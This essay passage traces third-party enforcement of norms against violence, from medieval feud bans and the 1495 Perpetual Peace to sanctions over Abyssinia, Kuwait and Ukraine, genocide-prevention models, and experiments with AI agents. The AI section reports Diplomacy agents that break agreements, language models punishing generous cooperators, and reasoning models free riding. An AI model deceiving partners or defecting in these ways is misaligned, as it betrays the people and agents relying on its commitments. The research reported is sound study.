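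Historians disagree about how much violence there was for the Peace of God to reduce. Georges Duby argued that the old public courts collapsed around the year 1000 and left the countryside to violent castle lords. Dominique Barthélemy replied that the change was much less sudden, that the monks who described the disorder were often in dispute with the lords they accused, and that custom already limited feuds. If he is right, the councils did more to adjust existing limits on violence than to end anarchy. No one has figures for killings before and after, so the number of lives saved cannot be estimated. The movement seems to have had most effect where a strong ruler took it over, as Duke William did in Normandy in 1047. William then enforced the peace, and he had his own reasons for wanting his vassals to stop fighting.

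### The Perpetual Peace of 1495

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe, contained hundreds of principalities, bishoprics, free cities and small lordships. Nearly all had some armed force of their own, and the emperor was too weak to police them. German law had long accepted the feud as a way to pursue a claim if the challenger gave proper notice. Emperors and princes had often suspended feuds for a few years at a time. In August 1495, Maximilian I and the Diet, the Empire's assembly, met at Worms and banned feuds permanently.

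The Perpetual Peace forbade anyone of any rank to make war on another member of the Empire, rob him or seize his castles. A new Imperial Chamber Court was to hear their disputes instead. Whoever broke the peace fell under the imperial ban, so others could attack him and take his property without penalty, which is the rule of standing in legal form. Anyone who sheltered or helped an outlaw also faced punishment, so the law contained a metanorm too.

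The court had no troops, and at first it relied on whoever was willing to carry out its judgments. In 1519 Duke Ulrich of Württemberg seized the free city of Reutlingen. The Swabian League, an alliance of princes, nobles and cities in the south-west, drove him out of his duchy within a few months. The League then handed Württemberg to the Habsburgs, the emperor's family, who paid its military expenses in return.

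Franz von Sickingen was a knight who made a fortune from feuds. Maximilian put him under the ban for attacking the city of Worms, but later needed soldiers, so he lifted the ban and hired him. In 1522 Sickingen attacked the Archbishop of Trier. This time two neighbouring princes, the Elector Palatine and the Landgrave of Hesse, joined the archbishop and besieged Sickingen in his castle, where he died of his wounds in 1523. The landgrave had his own grievance against Sickingen, who had extorted a large sum from Hesse a few years earlier.

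The Empire gradually turned such improvised alliances into a duty. It had divided most of its territory into regions called Circles, ten of them from 1512, and a law of 1555 made each Circle responsible for enforcing the peace within its borders. A Circle that was too weak could call on its neighbours, up to a total of five. These rules settle in advance who must act and let the force grow until it is larger than the offender's, which addresses two difficulties that the five clans face.

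The rule against sheltering outlaws faced a major test in the 1560s. The knight Wilhelm von Grumbach seized the city of Würzburg in a feud with its bishop and, once under the imperial ban, found refuge with Duke John Frederick of Saxony at Gotha. The duke refused to give him up, so the emperor put the duke under the ban too. Elector August of Saxony besieged Gotha and took it in 1567. Grumbach was executed, and the duke spent the rest of his life in captivity. There are few documented cases of a ruler who lost so much for protecting a peace-breaker. But August also had a strong motive of his own, because his brother had taken the title of elector from John Frederick's father and the duke hoped to win it back.

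### Donauwörth

Forty years later the same system punished a weak city, and a strong neighbour benefited. Donauwörth, on the Danube, was a free city with a Lutheran majority and a small Catholic minority. In April 1606 a Lutheran crowd attacked a Catholic procession and tore up its banners. The Imperial Aulic Council, a second high court that answered only to the emperor, warned the city. After further trouble, Emperor Rudolf II placed the city under the ban in 1607.

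Donauwörth lay in the Swabian Circle, so enforcement should have fallen to the Duke of Württemberg, a Lutheran. Rudolf instead gave the task to Maximilian of Bavaria, a Catholic duke from the neighbouring Circle who had long shown an interest in the city. Maximilian's troops occupied Donauwörth in December 1607. He billed the city for the campaign, kept it as security for a debt it could not pay, and began making it Catholic.

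Maximilian had in effect collected a bounty, which is as dangerous here as it would be among the five clans. A punisher that keeps what it seizes gains just as much when the condemned party is innocent, or when the offence is minor, such as a brawl over a procession. It will therefore press the court to convict, and others will stop trusting the court's rulings.

Many Protestant princes in the Holy Roman Empire concluded that the emperor's court had come to serve the Catholic side. Several walked out of the Imperial Diet in 1608 and formed a military alliance, the Protestant Union. Catholic princes formed their own League in 1609 under Maximilian of Bavaria. When war broke out in Bohemia in 1618, few powerful third parties remained whom both sides would accept as neutral. The Thirty Years War that followed cut the Empire's population by between 15% and more than a third, mostly through disease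 and hunger.

### How far the Perpetual Peace reduced violence

Feuds between nobles became rare during the sixteenth century, and Grumbach's was among the last large ones. How much the law contributed to this decline is disputed. Princes were acquiring cannon that could destroy a knight's castle, and they offered nobles salaried posts that paid better than robbery. Both changes would have discouraged feuds even without a new court. But the Chamber Court heard tens of thousands of cases over three centuries, some over quarrels that would once have ended in a feud.

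German historians of the nineteenth century, who wanted a strong national state, dismissed the Empire's institutions as slow and feeble. Since the Second World War, many historians have judged them more favourably, pointing out how often they settled disputes between unequal neighbours. There is evidence for both views. The peace worked fairly well against knights and minor princes, whom a few neighbours could defeat without losing too much. It worked badly against the greatest princes and the emperor himself, and it broke down altogether when those who could have punished violations split into two camps.

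The survival of the smallest members is perhaps the best evidence in its favour. About fifty free cities, many with only a few thousand inhabitants, still existed at the end of the eighteenth century beside princes who could easily have conquered them. Rivalry between the princes may explain some of this, since Austria would not have wanted Bavaria to annex its neighbours. But by 1803 France had defeated the Empire, and its larger members no longer expected anyone to defend the old order. They absorbed all but six of the cities within months.

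## The ban on conquest and genocide among states

When the larger German states absorbed the free cities, European law still treated conquest as an ordinary way to gain territory. A state that won a province in war and kept it in the peace treaty became its lawful owner, and neutral states accepted the change. During the twentieth century, governments outlawed conquest and genocide but created no police force to stop either, so enforcement depends on what uninvolved states are willing to do.

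### What the rules forbid

In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, fifteen states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and most other states later joined. The pact provides for no court or army, but its preamble, much like the imperial ban, takes away an offender's standing. A signatory that goes to war loses the benefits of the treaty, so the others no longer owe it peace.

Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence, whether or not they declare war. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* calls it the clearest statement of the norm against conquest. The Charter allows force in self-defence, including by states that come to a victim's aid, and force authorised by the Security Council. Authorisation requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France,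 Russia or the United States. Article 2(4) also binds those five, but each can stop the Council from punishing itself or its friends.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 also applies inside a state's own borders. It defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts include killing members of the group, imposing living conditions meant to destroy it physically, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. The definition does not cover political parties or social classes.

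States that join the Genocide Convention promise to prevent genocide as well as punish it, so a state can break the law by failing to act. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had broken this duty, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation. Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces that killed about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, and it had done nothing to restrain them.

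Leaders who plan or start a clearly illegal war commit the crime of aggression. Punishing them personally addresses the problem of raiders who keep the gain while the rest of their clan bears the penalty. The Allied tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo convicted German and Japanese leaders of an earlier version of the crime. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has been able to try it since 2018, but unless the Security Council refers the case, the court cannot try anyone from a state that has not joined it, such as Russia or the United States.

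### Enforcement without police

The mildest penalty for conquest is non-recognition. After Japan seized Manchuria, the American secretary of state Henry Stimson announced in January 1932 that his government would not recognise the result, and the League of Nations soon took the same position. Governments that refuse recognition continue to treat the land as the victim's when they sign treaties or rule on who owns property there. This requires little sacrifice, so many are willing to do it. Non-recognition had little effect on Japan, which kept Manchuria until 1945.

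Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that measures short of force can amount to law enforcement. Critics say that international law isn't really law because no international police force backs it. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that this assumes all law works like the law of a modern state, where officials enforce the rules themselves with physical force. Medieval Iceland and the medieval Church both left much of the enforcement to other people, who shunned or excluded the offender. The World Trade Organization and the Universal Postal Union likewise rely on member states to withhold benefits from a state that breaks the rules.

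Hathaway and Shapiro link the design of these systems to the problems enforcers face. If outcasting harms those who carry it out, the rules can make it mandatory. If the injured state is too weak to hurt the offender by excluding it, the rules can bring in third parties. If the punisher profits from outcasting and so finds it too attractive, the rules can require a court ruling or limit the penalty. Bavaria's seizure of Donauwörth shows that a ruling alone may not be enough when the punisher can keep what it takes.

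They also list three limits on outcasting: it works only on a state that values cooperation, it favours powerful states over weak ones, and it is nonviolent. All three matter for conquest, because cutting off trade ends an occupation only if the occupying state's government decides that the province is worth less than the trade.

### How much conquest has declined

Political scientists agree that states conquer much less land than they used to, but disagree about whether states have stopped trying. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, compared wars over territory since 1648. About 80% of those before 1945 ended with territory changing hands, compared with about 30% afterwards. Hathaway and Shapiro (2017), in *The Internationalists*, used data from the Correlates of War project, which records wars and territorial changes since 1816. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial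 Conquest After 1945*, collected new data on attempts at conquest, including ones that did not lead to war.

| Study | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Zacher | Share of territorial wars after which land changed hands | Fell from about 80% before 1945 to about 30% |
| Hathaway and Shapiro | Area conquered per year | Fell from about 295,000 km² in 1816–1928 to about 15,000 km² after 1948 |
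| Altman | Attempts to seize territory, large or small | Attempts on whole states became rare, but small seizures continued |

These findings are compatible. Suppose there is one conquest of 100,000 km² in the first decade and ten of 100 km² each in the next. The area conquered falls by 99%, while the number of conquests rises tenfold. If nobody fights back against the ten smaller conquests, a list of wars will include none of them.

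Counts of conquest also depend on whether they include conquests that other states did not recognise. According to *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, one of Hathaway and Shapiro's charts counts only conquests that other states accepted, and shows almost none after 1948. Such a chart would omit land held without recognition. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney 2024) reports that peace treaties and legal changes of border have become rare, while wars increasingly end in a fait accompli that others refuse to recognise. Counting only accepted transfers therefore makes the decline in conquest look steeper than it was.

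*Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* also disputes when the decline began. Hathaway and Shapiro emphasise the 1928 pact, but in their own data conquest levelled off after the 1890s and the area taken per decade then fell. Treating 1816–1928 as a single period hides this. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, likewise finds limits on conquest among nineteenth-century imperial powers, although those limits gave colonised peoples little protection.

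### Whether the norm caused the decline

Altman finds little evidence that the ban on conquest caused its decline. If states had come to respect borders, they should have stopped taking small areas as well as large ones. They still take small ones, choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison, seizing them quickly and hoping the victim will not fight. Seizures of this kind have not become less common. He concludes that the danger of war restrains states, and that conquest declined because war became rarer.

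The five clans would probably behave in the same way. C may be willing to give up 1 to stop A's raids if it has a one-in-four chance of being the next victim. Suppose instead that A takes only a small cove from B, so that A gains 0.3 and B loses 0.5. With the same chance of losing a cove of its own, C has an expected loss of only 0.125, so it does better by ignoring the seizure. After ten coves, A has gained as much as it would from a raid. Continued small seizures therefore show that nobody enforces the norm against minor offences, but the norm may still have an effect on larger ones.

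The motives for small seizures also make them hard to deter. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) argues that the value of the land seldom explains them. States more often seize territory so that others will see them do it, and the plan may come from officers seeking to advance their careers. A trade penalty on the whole country does little to discourage an officer whose promotion depends on the operation.

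Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2009), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, give the norm more credit. They measured its strength by the treaties states had signed over two centuries, and found that general guarantees of territorial integrity reduced conflict over territory. The strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted the norm, as one would expect if third parties enforced it. Treaties that banned only violent gains, however, went together with more conflict. (States may sign such treaties mainly where they already expect trouble.)

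Nuclear weapons are a good explanation of why the great powers have not invaded one another since 1945. They explain less well why the more than 180 states without them have mostly kept their territory, though some of these states have a nuclear ally. Nuclear weapons can also protect an attacker from punishment.

Economic change is a more general explanation. Trade, which makes alliances worth keeping in Jackson and Nei's model, may also have made land less worth taking. PoliSciData summarises research on territorial competition over the past 200 years. Across 160 statistical models, states with land-oriented economies competed more for territory, whether they were democracies or autocracies. The share of such states has fallen worldwide, which would fit a decline in conquest that began before the legal ban.

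American power probably matters too. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, regards the norm against conquest as the main reason for the sudden fall in conquest after 1945, and the United States as one of the norm's chief supporters. That support was partly convenient, since Fazal notes that the United States had finished its own expansion across North America by the time Woodrow Wilson defended territorial integrity. Wilson also ignored Egyptian and Indian appeals for self-determination. After invading Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States overthrew both governments but left their borders alone, so it respected the ban on annexation but violated both countries' sovereignty. No state imposed sanctions on it for invading Iraq in 2003, although many considered the war illegal.

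All these causes grew stronger over roughly the same decades, so counts of conquests can't separate their effects well. Individual cases show more clearly what third parties did.

### Abyssinia, 1935–36

Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935. Both were members of the League of Nations, whose covenant treated an attack on one member as an act of war against all. Within days about fifty governments agreed that Italy was the aggressor. In November they stopped lending to Italy, buying its goods, and selling it arms and some raw materials. The coalition was unusually broad, but its sanctions left out the measures most likely to stop the war. Members went on selling Italy oil, and Britain and France kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

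The burden of stronger measures against Italy would have fallen very unevenly. Britain had the only navy in the region that could have enforced a blockade, and its leaders worried about losing ships to Italy while Germany and Japan were rearming. France wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. Some weaker countries bore more than their share of the burden, such as Yugoslavia, which gave up one of its largest export markets. Austria and Hungary refused to take part, and the United States, which was not a member of the League, remained free to sell oil.

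In December the British and French foreign ministers secretly drew up a plan to give Italy much of Abyssinia. Newspapers published it, and the outcry in Britain forced the foreign minister, Samuel Hoare, to resign. Italian troops took Addis Ababa the following May, and the League ended its sanctions in July. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later said that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. That may be an exaggeration, but the sanctions clearly did less harm to Italy than its government was willing to accept.

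### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and announced its annexation within a week. The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, declared the annexation void, and in November authorised members to use force if Iraq did not leave by 15 January 1991. The Soviet Union, which might once have vetoed the use of force, voted in favour, and China abstained. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February.

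The 1991 Gulf War is the clearest modern case of third parties reversing a conquest by force, and it succeeded in large part because they shared the burden. The war cost the United States about $61 billion, but other governments covered about $54 billion of it. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait paid the most, and Japan and Germany contributed large sums without sending troops to fight. The five clans could share the burden in the same way if D and E compensated C for punishing A.

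The coalition also rewarded helpers and penalised some who held back. The United States cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's debt. When Yemen would not side against Iraq, Saudi Arabia withdrew the special residence rights of Yemeni workers, and some 800,000 of them went home. The United States cut off most of its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against the use of force. No law required these rewards and penalties, but they worked as a metanorm by pressing other states to help enforce the ban on conquest.

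Conditions for enforcing the ban were unusually favourable. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no great power on its side, and the coalition was far stronger. The coalition's members also wanted to keep Kuwait's oil, and possibly Saudi Arabia's, out of Saddam Hussein's hands. The case therefore doesn't show that states would have gone to war for a victim whose fate barely affected them.

### Ukraine since 2022

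Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and third parties responded with fairly limited sanctions. In February 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine and vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. In the General Assembly, where there is no veto, 141 states voted to condemn it, 5 voted against and 35 abstained, including China and India. Russia announced the annexation of four more regions that September.

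Russia's nuclear weapons made it too dangerous for other states to fight for Ukraine. Ukraine's supporters instead armed it and imposed sanctions on Russia, including a freeze on about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The Kiel Institute, a German research body, estimates that by the end of 2024 European donors had provided about €132 billion in aid and the United States about €114 billion. Ukrainians did almost all the fighting on their own side, while North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to help Russia.

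Western governments tried to limit how much their sanctions hurt their own countries, especially in the case of oil, which the League had left out of its sanctions. The European Union stopped buying most seaborne Russian crude, but it and the G7 countries let their firms ship and insure Russian oil for other buyers if the price was below a cap. They feared that removing all Russian oil from the market would make prices jump worldwide. India, which had bought only about 2% of its imported oil from Russia before the war, was soon buying more than a third of it there at a discount.

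By the end of 2025 Russia had failed to conquer Ukraine but still occupied about a fifth of it. Third parties had made Russia's losses from the attack far greater than its leaders seem to have expected, but they acted too late to deter it. The weak response to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 may have contributed to the leaders' misjudgment.

### Secondary sanctions as a metanorm

Ordinary sanctions stop a country's own citizens and firms from trading with an offender. Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners who continue to trade with it, and are the closest thing states have to a regular penalty for undermining enforcement. They also avoid the main weakness of the metanorm among the five clans, where C's threat to punish D for staying at home was not very credible because C had to give up 1 to carry it out. The United States loses little by closing a foreign bank's dollar accounts,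 while the bank may lose much of its business.

In December 2023 the United States threatened to do this to foreign banks that handled significant payments for Russia's arms industry. Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and in March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia were about 16% lower than a year before. The threat made trade slower and more expensive, but traders then found smaller banks and intermediaries, and trade between China and Russia still reached a record for 2024.

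Powerful bystanders are harder to threaten. In August 2025 the United States added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, but it imposed no comparable tariff on China, the largest buyer. China could have retaliated by withholding goods that American industry needs. A metanorm enforced this way is best at deterring weak states from helping an attacker, but their help matters least to a strong one.

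It also depends on the aims of the state that controls access to the main currency. Since 1996, the European Union has forbidden European firms by law to comply with certain American secondary sanctions, first over Cuba and later over Iran. It did so because it rejected the policies behind them. A state with this power can enforce almost any rule, like the punishers in Boyd and Richerson's model, and nobody can easily punish it for failing to enforce the ban on conquest.

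The ICC has a metanorm without such power behind it. Its members have a duty to arrest anyone under an ICC warrant, including Vladimir Putin, for whom it issued one in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Mongolia, a member, received him in September 2024 and did not arrest him. The judges found that Mongolia had broken its obligations and referred the matter to the other members, who have no agreed penalty for failing to make an arrest.

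### Whether the ban is weakening

The most worrying recent evidence is the change in American policy. In February 2025 the General Assembly again called on Russia to withdraw from Ukraine. Only 93 states voted in favour, 65 abstained, and 18 voted against, including Russia and the United States. The wording differed from that of 2022, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but the United States had clearly reversed its position. New American aid to Ukraine had almost stopped, and in November an American draft peace plan proposed treating Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice.

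In January 2026 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. The United States, the most powerful supporter of the ban on conquest, was threatening to penalise states for backing a possible victim. Trump dropped the threat within days and said he would not use force.

RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) argues that the norm is crumbling. It warns that other powers may be more tempted by conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if other states recognise the transfer. Recognition would turn an unpunished offence into a precedent that others could cite. But the expected penalty also matters, and a leader in another country could reasonably conclude from Ukraine that the penalty for conquest is still severe.

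Data over a longer period give less support for a sudden collapse. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) introduces Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Large conquests have become less common, but small seizures have continued since 1945 and have often started wars by miscalculation. On this evidence, the invasion of Ukraine stands out because of its size.

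Nearly all governments also still claim to respect territorial integrity, and hardly anyone argues that a state may annex land it has taken by force, as Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others* points out. Russia staged referendums in the regions it occupied and presented their annexation as the inhabitants' choice. Such pretences suggest that the rule still has some influence. But fewer third parties are willing to make sacrifices to enforce it, which is a clearer sign that it is weakening.

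### How organisers prepare a population for genocide

A norm that protects borders doesn't stop a government from killing its own people, and it can deter outsiders from helping them. In *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, Anderton and Brauer (2019) estimate about 100 million deaths related to mass atrocities since 1900, in peacetime as well as in war. In another survey, they report 202 cases of genocide or mass atrocity by states between 1900 and 2013.

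*The Social Evolution of Genocide Across Time and Geographic Space* (Anderton, 2015) models how the organisers win over the population they need. It takes their aim as given and describes only the perpetrators' own group. In an example village, each person is either peaceful or aggressive, which includes merely going along with violence against outsiders. Villagers meet at random and get the following payoffs.

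| | Meets an aggressive villager | Meets a peaceful villager |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive villager gets | a | b |
| Peaceful villager gets | c | d |

People tend to copy whichever attitude is better rewarded. If r is the share of aggressive villagers, an aggressive person can expect ar + b(1 − r) from a meeting and a peaceful one cr + d(1 − r). When a is greater than c and d is greater than b, each attitude does better once it is common enough. Aggression spreads if r is above

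(d − b)/[(a − c) + (d − b)].

In Anderton's example a = 2, b = 1.5, c = 1 and d = 2, so the threshold is one third, and a village where 20% are aggressive would become entirely peaceful. The organisers then send in supporters, which raises the aggressive share to 25%. They also reward those who cooperate, which raises a to 2.2, and harass those who don't, which lowers d to 1.8. The threshold drops to 20%, so the whole village becomes aggressive. Nazi officials in occupied Europe used comparable methods, such as seizing property, subsidising German settlers and severely punishing anyone who helped the victims.

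Outsiders can counter this with peacekeepers, sanctions, protection for dissenters or threats of prosecution, but delay makes this much harder. Suppose the village has 10,000 people and peacekeepers count as peaceful residents. When 25% of the villagers are aggressive, outsiders need just over 2,500 peacekeepers to bring the share below the 20% threshold. If they wait until half are aggressive, they need more than 15,000. Sanctions must also be stronger if they come later. They need to reduce *a* from 2.2 to just below 1.9 when 25% are aggressive, but to below 1.3 when half are.

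Where peacekeepers go also matters. In a version of the model where people interact only with their eight nearest neighbours, Anderton found that 15 peacekeepers failed to stop a growing cluster of aggression but 20 succeeded if they entered it together. The exact numbers have no practical meaning, and peacekeepers in the model never come under attack. The model also takes their arrival as given, so it can show why acting early would take less effort but not why other states would act at all.

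His example of successful prevention is Côte d'Ivoire. President Laurent Gbagbo lost an election in November 2010 and refused to leave, and his supporters began killing civilians. The UN recognised his opponent as the winner, and West African states cut the government's access to banks, so Gbagbo struggled to pay his soldiers and officials. In April 2011 UN and French forces attacked his heavy weapons, and he was soon arrested. Estimates of the civilians killed that year range from several hundred to at least 3,000. Nobody can know whether genocide would otherwise have followed, but outsiders changed what Gbagbo's supporters could expect to gain.

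### Rwanda

In Rwanda, Hutu extremists killed about 800,000 people in 1994, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Events in the southern prefecture of Butare closely followed Anderton's model. The prefect opposed the killing, and Butare stayed comparatively calm for nearly two weeks after the genocide began on 7 April. The government then dismissed him, and the interim president came and urged people to "work", a euphemism for killing. Soldiers and militiamen arrived from elsewhere, and mass killing soon followed. The organisers had removed a protector of peaceful people, changed what residents could expect if they resisted, and brought in aggressive outsiders.

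They also planned to influence the third parties, which the model does not cover. About 2,500 UN peacekeepers were already in the country. In January an informant had warned their commander, Roméo Dallaire, that extremists intended to kill Belgian soldiers to make Belgium withdraw. They killed ten on the first day of the genocide. According to E-International Relations, public support for the mission collapsed, partly because Americans remembered the soldiers they had lost in Somalia the year before. Belgium pulled out, and on 21 April the Security Council cut the force to 270.

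The organisers only had to make staying more dangerous for the peacekeepers than foreign governments would accept to save Rwandan lives. In the five-clan example, C might punish A for fear of being next, but no government in Brussels or Washington had that fear, and none faced a serious penalty for leaving. American officials avoided the word "genocide" for weeks, partly because they worried that using it would create pressure to act.

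Estimates differ on how many lives intervention could have saved. Dallaire believed that about 5,000 well-equipped troops could have stopped much of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman calculated that even a large American force, sent as soon as Washington could have recognised the genocide, would have arrived too late for most victims and saved about 125,000 people. His argument applies less to troops who were already in Rwanda. About 2,000 people had taken shelter with Belgian soldiers at a school in Kigali, and militiamen killed most of them after the soldiers left on 11 April.

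The kind of intervention matters as well as its speed. In Kydd's game-theoretic model of the Syrian civil war, supporting the rebels until they are as strong as the government prolongs the war and leads the government to commit more atrocities, whereas penalizing the government for atrocities can reduce them under some conditions. Aid that only prevents either side from winning may therefore lead to more civilian deaths.

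Since the Rwandan genocide, uninvolved states have used courts more. Mashkovich's *Bystanders No More* examines how third states' duties under the Genocide Convention have developed, particularly through the International Court of Justice. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar over the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, although none of the victims were Gambian. The court accepted that any party to the convention may bring such a case. Suing is much safer than sending soldiers, so a small country can do it without waiting for the great powers. In 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya, but it has no troops, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action to enforce its rulings.

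## Punishment and norms in groups of AI agents

Researchers can rerun an experiment with artificial agents under a different rule to see what changes, which is impossible with historical cases such as the League of Nations' sanctions. Several teams have let such agents sanction one another. Most of these experiments are about sharing resources or following rules, and very few involve violence between groups, even in simulation, so they are only indirect evidence about a norm against killing.

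How AI agents acquire their behaviour affects why they punish. A reinforcement learning agent starts out knowing nothing and gradually does more of whatever earns it points, so it will keep punishing others only if this earns points. A language model has learned from human writing, in which people often describe and approve of punishing cheats, so it may punish because people in its position would, even when it gains nothing.

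### Learning to enforce a taboo

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of how reinforcement learning agents come to enforce a rule that benefits them all. The team published a fuller version in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

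Eight agents at a time roam a two-dimensional world and eat berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour are poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats one, every further berry is worth only 1 point to it. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly learn which one poisoned it. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target.

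The researchers compared three versions of this world:

1. There are no rules.
2. The poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour in the view of the others, and whoever hits it with the beam gains 15 points instead of losing 20.
3. A harmless berry is taboo as well, with the same consequences. The researchers call this a "silly rule".

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. Groups with a taboo also earned more in total, even after subtracting losses from punishment. Groups with the silly rule did better still for part of the training. When Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods, these groups earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the result for the sixth was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

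The proposed explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise punishing. Agents have no reason to respect a taboo until others have learned to punish those who break it, and chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to have much less poisoning later (r = −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. The 2020 version also reports that some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, while none that also had the silly one did.

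Raids may be decades apart, so groups could get too little practice at enforcing a norm against killing between them. Five clans that regularly joined in fining one another for minor offences, such as fishing in the wrong cove, might be better prepared to act together after a raid. This is only an analogy, since the agents practised steering and aiming.

The researchers also built solutions to two of the hardest problems into the simulation, which identified every offender correctly and rewarded whoever punished one. A punisher loses 1 in the five-clan example, but in the simulation it gains 15 while the group as a whole loses 20. The study therefore explains how agents learn to enforce a rule when they gain from doing so, but not why they would enforce it otherwise. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the norms themselves and did not show how norms could emerge.

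### Sanctions that agents choose or have built in

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) let reinforcement learning agents misbehave by punishing those who had cooperated or by leaving punishment to others. Some populations had only second-party punishment, some only third-party punishment, and some both. The researchers also varied whether agents had reputations and could choose their partners.

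Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than second-party punishment, and combining the two produced the most cooperation after the least training. But populations with second-party punishment earned significantly more in total. Punishment lowers the earnings of both the punisher and the punished, so a population can become more cooperative and poorer at the same time. This trade-off may not be worthwhile when the offence is failing to share, but it looks better when the offence is killing, because the victim loses much more.

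Reputation can help or harm enforcement. Agents may accept a loss to punish a cheat if this makes them more attractive as partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi warn that competition for partners can also encourage agents to punish cooperators to damage a rival's standing. Similarly, a clan could accuse a peaceful neighbour of shirking to replace it as an ally.

The board game Diplomacy is closer to relations between states, since its players command the armies of European powers and make agreements with each other. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), agents that could negotiate did better than agents that could not, but they lost to "deviators" that made agreements and broke them. The researchers then built two types of defender. One stopped communicating with a player that had broken an agreement with it, and the other spent the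 rest of the game trying to reduce that player's success. Agents that could learn when to cheat these defenders ended up breaking agreements very rarely.

This is second-party punishment, because each defender reacted only to broken agreements of its own. But it suggests that artificial enforcers could make more credible threats. Among the five clans, C's threat to punish a shirker is weak because C would rather not carry it out after someone shirks. An agent whose program changes its goal after a breach doesn't have this reluctance, and others will believe its threat if they know how it works.

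### Language models as third-party punishers

Several recent experiments let language models punish an unfair division of money. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a model with $10 of its own observes one player divide $30 with another. The model can give up part of its $10 to eliminate everything the divider kept. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 all punished often, and several of the five models tested came close to the human rate.

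*Outraged AI* (2025) found much larger differences between models and people. o3-mini's odds of punishing were 11.7 times those of people, GPT-3.5's were 34.8 times and DeepSeek-R1's were 44.9 times. If a person punishes one division in five, a punisher with 11.7 times those odds would punish about three in four.

People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as they stood to lose more by punishing. The models almost always punished even a slight inequality. Their punishment rate jumped between an equal split of 15 to 15 and a split of 16 to 14, then stayed about as high for worse splits. The size of the loss from punishing generally affected the models less than it affected people.

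A bystander that punishes raids however much it loses by doing so would be useful to the five clans, because two punishers are enough to deter a raid if they are certain to act. But if the punisher imposes the same penalty for a small offence, such as taking one cove, as for a large one, such as taking a whole territory, an attacker has no reason to stop at the small one.

Language models also lose nothing real when they pay to punish in these games, because they have nothing to spend the money on. People in the Papua New Guinea experiment gave up kina they could have taken home. High rates of punishment by models are therefore weak evidence that they would keep enforcing a norm if doing so used up something they needed, such as computing power for their own tasks.

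In repeated games, language models have been worse at enforcement. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares them with people in a game where players contribute to a common fund and can punish each other. The models tended to punish the players who had contributed most, so contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without it.

People sometimes punish generous players too, often in retaliation for earlier punishment, but retaliation does not explain the models' behavior. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.12. The models also targeted high contributors starting in the first round, before anyone had punished them. The wording of the sanction did not explain the pattern either.

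Models that reason at length before they answer are not necessarily more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose whether to join an institution that allows sanctions and how much to contribute to the common good. The paper's main finding is that reasoning models become free riders. Yet o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also reasoning models, punished readily in *Outraged AI*. One possible explanation is that *Outraged AI* used a famous experiment, in which a player divides a sum of money in front of a witness, so the models' training data shows what people usually do. The data would contain fewer examples to copy for a game with several rounds and many players.

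### Diners with a metanorm

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, added a metanorm. They used the language model Llama-3-70B to play eight characters who meet in two groups of four and split the bill for a meal. Each character can order a budget meal or an expensive one that the others help pay for. The prompt assigns each character one of four strategies, based on Boyd and Richerson's model:

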